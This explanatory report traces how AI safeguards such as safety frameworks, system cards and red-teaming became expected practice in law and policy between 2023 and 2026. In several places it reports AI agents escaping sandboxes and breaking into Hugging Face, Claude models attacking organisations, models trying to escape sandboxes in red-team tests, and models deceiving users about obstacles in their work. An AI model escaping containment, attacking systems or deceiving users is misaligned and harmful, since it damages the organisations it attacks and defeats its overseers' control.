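# How quickly AI safeguards moved from novelty to expected practice, 2023 to 2026

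## How a new safeguard becomes something a regulator can expect

AI safeguards are measures that developers take to find out what harm a model could do and to prevent it. Between 2023 and 2026, several went from being the habits of one or two companies to appearing in official codes and statutes. The most important companies in this history are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Laws define this group in different ways. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, that class currently means models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

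Eight safeguards spread widely enough in those years for their adoption to be worth dating. Two are documents. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections follow. A system card is a report on tests, risks and safeguards that is released with a model. Two are kinds of testing. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and in third-party evaluation, a body outside the developer does the testing. The other four are protections in daily use: classifiers (separate models that read what goes in and out of the main model and block dangerous content), security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone could copy to obtain it), identity checks on users who want riskier capabilities, and marks that identify machine-made content.

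### The pledges and the law

The early promises were voluntary. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight pledges to the US government, known as the White House commitments. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, guard unreleased weights and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Other companies joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Chinese and Middle Eastern ones, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each promised to publish a safety framework, but not all did so on time.

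The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, turned some of this into duties. Since 2 August 2025, its Article 55 has required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure. The article gives little detail, so independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

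### When common practice gains legal force

A safeguard becomes expected practice once a regulator, court or auditor could reasonably ask developers to have it or explain why they don't. British safety regulation, American negligence law and the EU Code each have a benchmark for deciding when a safeguard has reached that point, and none relies only on counting how many companies have adopted it.

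British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in principle means weighing each further precaution against its cost. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, rarely does this calculation from scratch. Its inspectors look for "relevant good practice", the measures HSE accepts as a benchmark for whether an employer has reduced a risk far enough. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors, lists its sources as approved codes of practice, HSE guidance, recognised standards, and industry practice that suits the employer's activities. It treats good practice as the "minimum compliance standard". An employer whose good practice fully meets ALARP need not argue separately about costs, feasibility or remaining risk, although the legal duty to consider them still applies. HSE acknowledges that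 good practice does not exist for some hazards and is too narrow for others.

An approved code is optional, but it carries more weight than the other sources because an employer who doesn't follow it takes on the burden of proof. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Management of health and safety at work*, an employer who is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant part of a code must show that it obeyed the law in some other way, or the court will find it at fault.

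American negligence law relies on courts rather than on inspectors or a list of requirements. After someone has been harmed, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. The custom of the trade can be evidence for either side, but it does not settle the matter. The classic case concerns the *T.J. Hooper*, one of two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews could not hear the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the owner in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a device that is already available.

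Hand later expressed the weighing of precautions as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party that omits a precaution is at fault if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. If L is catastrophic, a precaution with a small burden can be obligatory even when P is tiny. For advanced AI, nobody knows P well, so two competent experts could disagree about whether a developer was careless to omit a safeguard. The earlier tug case does establish that one early adopter can be enough to make a cheap safeguard look obligatory, and that a company cannot defend a poor safeguard merely by pointing at its competitors.

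The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also defines a standard higher than industry habit. It defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept, at a given time, as the best means of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A method can therefore be state of the art even if most companies don't use it.

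In one of the recitals, the opening statements of principle, signatories accept that taking appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art". They may use a less advanced method only if it lets them conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A modest model that clearly cannot help anyone build a weapon might meet this condition, but a frontier model that has only passed an older test probably would not.

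The Code is stricter about how a company measures a danger than about which protection it then picks. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, and the text of those measures contains no exception. They promise only "appropriate" safety mitigations, the protections that follow from the tests, and the glossary allows them to meet that standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A signatory that relies on a particular method must also keep a record of its reasons for choosing it, and produce them if the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, asks.

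### Who decides what the state of the art is

Because the benchmark moves, someone has to determine its current level. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on 29 April, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) criticise the Act and the Code for not specifying how to do this. Neither text establishes which measures qualify, how to judge between competing claims, or when new evidence should raise the standard.

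According to the memo, the state of the art emerges from scientific debate among scholars, civil society and independent experts, and developers' practice alone cannot determine it. This argument relies on the Code's glossary. If best practice is what providers accept, a standard that goes beyond best practice cannot also depend on their acceptance.

To make claims comparable, the authors propose three criteria that they ground in EU legal precedent. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by a think tank that co-wrote the memo, spells them out:

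- *Availability*: a developer can adopt the measure now; it is technically feasible and more than an aspiration.
- *Proportionality*: the measure gives the best effect for its burden, and where risks are high or uncertain the precautionary principle justifies a costlier one.
- *Verifiability*: people other than the developer can check the claim, which calls for documented methods and, for experiments, reproducible results.

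Some safeguards will be hard to make available and verifiable. A company that published exactly how its filter against weapons questions works would help people get around it. The Future Society accepts partial disclosure in such cases, but the independent check then depends on who is allowed to see the rest.

The proposed process has three steps. First, someone monitors for gaps in current risk management, such as when a new kind of risk appears. Then anyone, from a developer to a university group, may work on the gap and send evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether the measure meets the criteria and announces the new state of the art. Its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, would help where needed. The Future Society also wants a register of current state-of-the-art measures,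 with restricted access to the sensitive parts. These proposals are not binding. Without a procedure like this, each developer has to argue for its own reading of "forefront", and the AI Office has to answer case by case.

### What force the Code has

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed the Code in August 2025 as an adequate tool for showing compliance, but it is still not law. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that a signatory can be fined despite following the Code, though the AI Office will take its commitments into account when setting the amount. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. The firm suspects that the AI Office may in practice look for something comparable to the Code from such companies, although holding them to its exact terms would undermine the idea that signing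 is voluntary. In these respects the Code closely resembles a British approved code.

CSET overstated the reward for signing when it called it a "presumption of conformity". The drafters wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and the Act grants that presumption only for harmonised European standards.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had announced that it would not sign, is not listed, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither build nor plan to build a systemic-risk model, so some signatories may not have committed to it.

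### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish breaches during the first year the duties applied. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations of a model, demand corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

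The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and another concerned safety and security. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Lisbon in November that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. These questions about particular safeguards were backed by a legal duty.

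The summer's accidents were a harder test. During testing, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies further questions, on 6 November according to ECO. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security.

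In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these events. The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, however, that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that those unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

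### Dating the spread of a safeguard

Six adoption milestones make it possible to compare safeguards as different as a watermark and a locked server room. A safeguard can reach them in a different order from the one in the table, and it can skip one.

| Milestone | What fixes the date | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | A public record shows a developer applying the safeguard | Earlier private use leaves no date |
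| Joint pledge | Several companies promise the safeguard together | Some may already have it; others may never build it |
| Majority use | At least five of nine chosen developers have it | Weak versions count too |
| Official code | A code or guidance with government backing includes it | Companies can usually decline to follow it |
| Law enacted | A legislature passes a law that requires it | The duty may start much later |
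| Duty in force | The requirement begins to bind developers | The power to fine may come later still |

The AI Act shows why the last two rows are separate. The EU enacted it in 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later.

The nine developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China. The set is fixed so that the count doesn't shift as companies come and go. Because five of the nine are American, a safeguard can reach a majority without any European or Chinese developer using it. Microsoft and Amazon are outside the set even though both signed the EU Code. Five of the nine have signed the whole Code or its safety chapter: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI.

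### Pledges, policies and working safeguards

Counting is also weak because a pledge, a published policy, and a working safeguard can all pass for adoption. A pledge is a promise, and a policy describes what a company does or intends to do, but a working safeguard changes the outcome when someone attacks the model or the model misbehaves. Pledges and policies are public and easy to date, so it is tempting to treat them as proof of a working safeguard.

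*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares company documents with a draft of the code's safety chapter. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies, but it cautioned that this did not indicate legal compliance. In July 2025, CSET wrote that the final chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". The two findings are compatible because the first is about whether a handful of companies have written something that matches each measure, while the second is about how thoroughly companies manage risk overall.

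The evidence CSET gathered on that second question was poor. Almost no company had defined acceptable levels of risk, and fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. A common practice can therefore be weak, or its strength can be unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management as limited.

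OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had both signed a Code whose security measures include sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model from reaching the outside world. Both companies had sandboxes, but agents escaped from them over the summer. Virkkunen said that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

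## Published safety frameworks

Safety frameworks have the clearest dates of the eight safeguards, because each is a public document that its company dates and numbers. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the framework limited development and release according to a model's level of risk. Google DeepMind came third. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

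Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. METR first compared published policies in August 2024, when it covered three companies' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the December 2025 edition, covered twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. On that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework a year and a half after Seoul.

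Five of the nine developers are among the twelve companies, a bare majority, and all five are American. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are missing, even though Mistral signed the EU Code.

### From threshold to protection

In a safety framework, a company promises to have stated protections in place if a model reaches stated levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction has the longest public record of use.

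In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. According to METR, Anthropic tested how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to this threshold by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology questions.

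Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but nor could it argue strongly that the risk was high, because passing those tests does not show that a novice could build a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time the trial finished.

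In May 2025 Anthropic chose to act as if its models had crossed the threshold, and activated the protections its policy required at that level, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic (2026) records in its list of past versions that it also amended a footnote that month so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it illustrates a basic weakness of the arrangement, because the company that has to meet the standard can edit it shortly before it applies.

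OpenAI's framework has two main levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the work could meet stricter security controls. Like Anthropic, it acted because it could not rule out the danger.

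### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. The last column of the table gives the number of companies on METR's lists that are in the nine-developer set.

| Element | Of the 12 frameworks | Of the nine developers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 5 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 5 |
| Protections on deployed models | 12 | 5 |
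| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 4 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 4 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 | 4 |
| Accountability measures | 12 | 5 |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | 5 |

All nine companies commit to some protection on deployed models and reserve the right to change their policies. Fewer than half say when they would stop building a model, and fewer than half promise to test hard enough to find a model's real limits. Those two commitments would burden a company the most.

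These counts are generous because METR records whether a framework contains an element, not how strong that element is. For example, xAI counts as having thresholds, although its framework mentions only thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Magic also counts, although its capability levels are illustrative and it promises to develop the detailed tests later. Nvidia and Cohere have no capability thresholds and focus more on risks in particular applications.

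### Counting the months

Frameworks have exact dates, so they can serve as the worked example for the other safeguards. Time is measured from the first version of Anthropic's framework and rounded to the nearest month.

| Milestone | Date | Months since 19 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | 19 September 2023 | 0 |
| Joint pledge (Seoul) | May 2024 | 8 |
| Official code (EU Code) | 10 July 2025 | 22 |
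| Law enacted (California's SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 24 |
| Majority use | December 2025 at the latest | 27 at most |
| Duty in force (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | 27 |

The EU Code came 21 months and 21 days after Anthropic's policy, which rounds to 22 months. The dates for SB 53, the California law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, come from the website TensorFeed. SB 53 fits this milestone better than the EU's AI Act, which is older but does not require a published framework. The date for majority use is the latest possible date, because it is when METR took its count, and the fifth developer may have published months earlier.

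The joint pledge came quickly, and the EU Code followed 14 months later. California's governor signed the state's law less than three months after the Code, and the duty took effect another three months later. The signing came two years and ten days after the first company document.

### The retreat from the pause

While lawmakers were taking up the idea, the companies that had started it were loosening their terms. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium" risk. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under this version OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

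Anthropic also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes how the clause broadened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

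Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. It no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which had implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not build them. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation.

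An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model. The promise covers two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are as good.

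Most people worry about a case between these two, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger and explains why the company decided to go ahead. It must also keep a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, though it does not treat these as hard commitments. The Roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) list a goal on internal red-teaming that the company met in October, almost three months early.

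### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's other reasons for changing its policy came from experience. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but nobody is persuaded by a model in the "zone of ambiguity" between safe and dangerous. Politics in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to reach the higher levels of protection alone. RAND, the think tank whose scale Anthropic uses for weight security, calls the top level "currently not possible". As a further reason, Williams and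 Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to support it on balance. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and the escape clause meant it never strictly had to. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will break. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

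They still had several objections. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. If the underlying problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the reports. The pause's value as a signal seems hardest to replace. Outsiders would have understood a halt at once, whereas a long report concluding that the risk is high but worth running will get much less attention.

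Less forgiving critics see little reason to trust the promises that replaced the pause, because many people had thought the pause was a binding promise and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some reject Anthropic's whole strategy, which it calls a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company leads others to improve. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic's "top" is itself badly inadequate, and that the company speeds up the race towards superhuman AI in order to pursue this strategy.

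### Two sets of documents

The new laws have led OpenAI and Anthropic to write compliance frameworks separate from their main safety frameworks. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same legal requirements.

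Much of OpenAI's legal document is familiar. Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats, almost word for word, the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But the document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had moved from the Preparedness Framework to its terms of service in April 2025, and describes the company's work on this risk as exploratory. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI says it does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but on paper this rule is firmer than a promise that depends on what a rival has released.

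After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI tightened its practice before the new text was ready, with a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20% to computing use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument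 of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

Anthropic has revised its policy three times since February. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, to request outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

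In November the policy may have had its first serious test. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before going public. The same month METR, which had been assessing the company since October, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That rate is very close to the threshold of two years' progress in one, so the two reports probably concern the same part of the policy.

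At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the 14 days left him nearly speechless.

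### A benchmark with weaker contents

A regulator can now treat having a framework as expected practice, but not promising to halt development. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, four of them from the nine-developer set. If Anthropic's conditional version no longer counts, those figures fall to seven and three. Frameworks became normal, and then compulsory in California, while promises to halt development became rarer. Actual pauses became more common in the same period, but the companies chose when to start and end most of them.

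How much this matters depends on the legal test. In principle, a company can't lower the EU's "state of the art" standard by weakening its own policy. An American court may treat the competitor clauses as evidence of custom, but following custom did not protect the tug owner from liability in *The T.J. Hooper*. A British-style inspector would find it harder to hold a company to the stricter policy, since "relevant good practice" depends partly on what the industry does.

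California requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. As a side effect, the company has a reason to promise less in that framework and put its more ambitious aims in a voluntary document that it can rewrite. Anthropic released version 3.0 eight weeks after the duty began, but there is no evidence that this incentive motivated it.

Both companies now say the remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on pace, but rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants shared thresholds because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first threshold should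 lie or how a company would pass it.

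## Pre-deployment red-teaming and system cards

A capability threshold only works if someone tests whether a model has reached it. Frontier developers do much of this testing by red-teaming a model before release, and they publish some of the results in a system card. Both practices became prominent with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*).

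Pre-deployment red-teaming and system cards both have roots before 2023. In 2018 and 2019 a group led by Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each trained model, a page or two describing its intended use and how well it worked for different groups of people. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but held back the full version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. In 2022 OpenAI combined outside testing with a published card for the first time, for its image generator DALL·E 2.

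### How outsiders tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that more than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. In each round, OpenAI guessed which areas were most dangerous, the experts probed them, and OpenAI changed the model or its filters before the next round.

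OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early had been trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, so its answers indicated what the model could do. GPT-4-launch had further training to refuse dangerous requests. The raw model, which had neither kind of training, was too awkward for expert testers to use.

To test whether GPT-4 could help people make weapons, testers put the same questions to it and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy, and OpenAI thought it would most help people without scientific training. But many answers were vague or wrong, especially when testers asked for multi-step instructions, and testers could not get the model to design a new biochemical substance.

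One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool that checked suppliers' catalogues, and asked it for substitutes for a leukaemia drug. The model found some that were for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier had insisted on a university address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether this was a mistake. The drug was benign, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same steps to find a substitute for a dangerous compound.

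The card also described a preliminary test by a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. The card disclosed that OpenAI, worried that the launch would speed up the race between developers, had asked forecasters to predict the effects of different plans. They expected that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce the racing. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it went ahead without fully taking the forecasters' advice.

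OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the exercise. Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company hand-picked the examples it published. Image input and custom fine-tuning (further training by customers) were out of scope. OpenAI described its safeguards as "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

### A red-teaming exercise in 2026

Companies now take the threat areas they test largely from their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against human interests. Other tests concern everyday harm. Another Anthropic card lists child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections in its contents.

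Red-teaming now involves automated attackers and paid members of the public as well as experts. Anthropic has tested resistance to prompt injection using outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will obey them.

OpenAI also uses its own models as testers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside a sandbox, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. These exercises test whether a model could escape the sandbox on its own, whereas GPT-4's testers mostly examined whether a malicious person could misuse the model.

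Developers have become more systematic about testing model versions with safeguards removed. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" version that had not learned to refuse. That version fell well below the ability needed to run a campaign unaided, and the fully trained version refused. Anthropic needs both results because a refusal alone doesn't show what an attacker could do after getting past it.

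The EU Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, far less than GPT-4's six months of testing. But companies now release models much faster. OpenAI published safety documents for new or updated models on 7 and 26 October 2026, 13 working days apart, and another by 21 November. Some of the testing must overlap or rely on results from closely related models.

### What happens when testers find something

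The card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is a useful recent example, partly because it contains bad news. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both models met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Tests showed that both models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI released them after adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse, a change that thezvi thought only partly fixed the problem.

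Findings can also lead a company to release a model with extra protection, or to withhold it:

- In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report*.
- Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was its most capable model yet at cyberattack tasks. Fable 5, which it released alongside Mythos 5, has classifiers that detect such work and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8.
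- OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Company insiders make deployment decisions. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team at Anthropic evaluates the model, a second criticises the findings, and the officer in charge of the scaling policy receives them before the chief executive "decides whatever he wants".

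Pre-deployment tests sometimes no longer show clearly how dangerous a model is. Opus 4.6 scored so high on Anthropic's cyberattack tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

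### Longer cards with different contents

System cards have grown much longer. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, the company produced a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Together the two documents are nearly four times as long as GPT-4's card.

System cards have shifted their focus from what a chatbot might say towards what an agent might do. GPT-4's card mostly covered harmful or false answers, but also economic effects and the model's ability to acquire power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October, has sections on whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and deceive users about obstacles in their work. It also has sections on users under 18 and on mental health.

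Developers now also revise system cards after publishing them. Six days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the model's card and recorded the change in a log on the second page.

Longer cards have not always been more informative. Google's model card for Argon says only that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which thezvi did not find reassuring. He often could not tell what the scores in the long report meant, and he made a similar complaint about OpenAI in *GPT 5.5*, where he could not find out exactly what one of the tests measured. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead.

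### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three leading companies released important models without a card:

| Model | Release | What happened | The company's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | A short card came about three weeks later | The release was "experimental", and Google had already done its safety testing |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | OpenAI published no system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
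| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | A card came in August | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

None of these releases broke a law requiring a public card. OpenAI's excuse has some support in the White House commitments, whose first version covered only models more powerful than any then available. Google's excuse is weaker because the public could already use the model, and labeling it "experimental" did not reduce its risk. For more than a month, Grok 4's users had only the adviser's statement to rely on.

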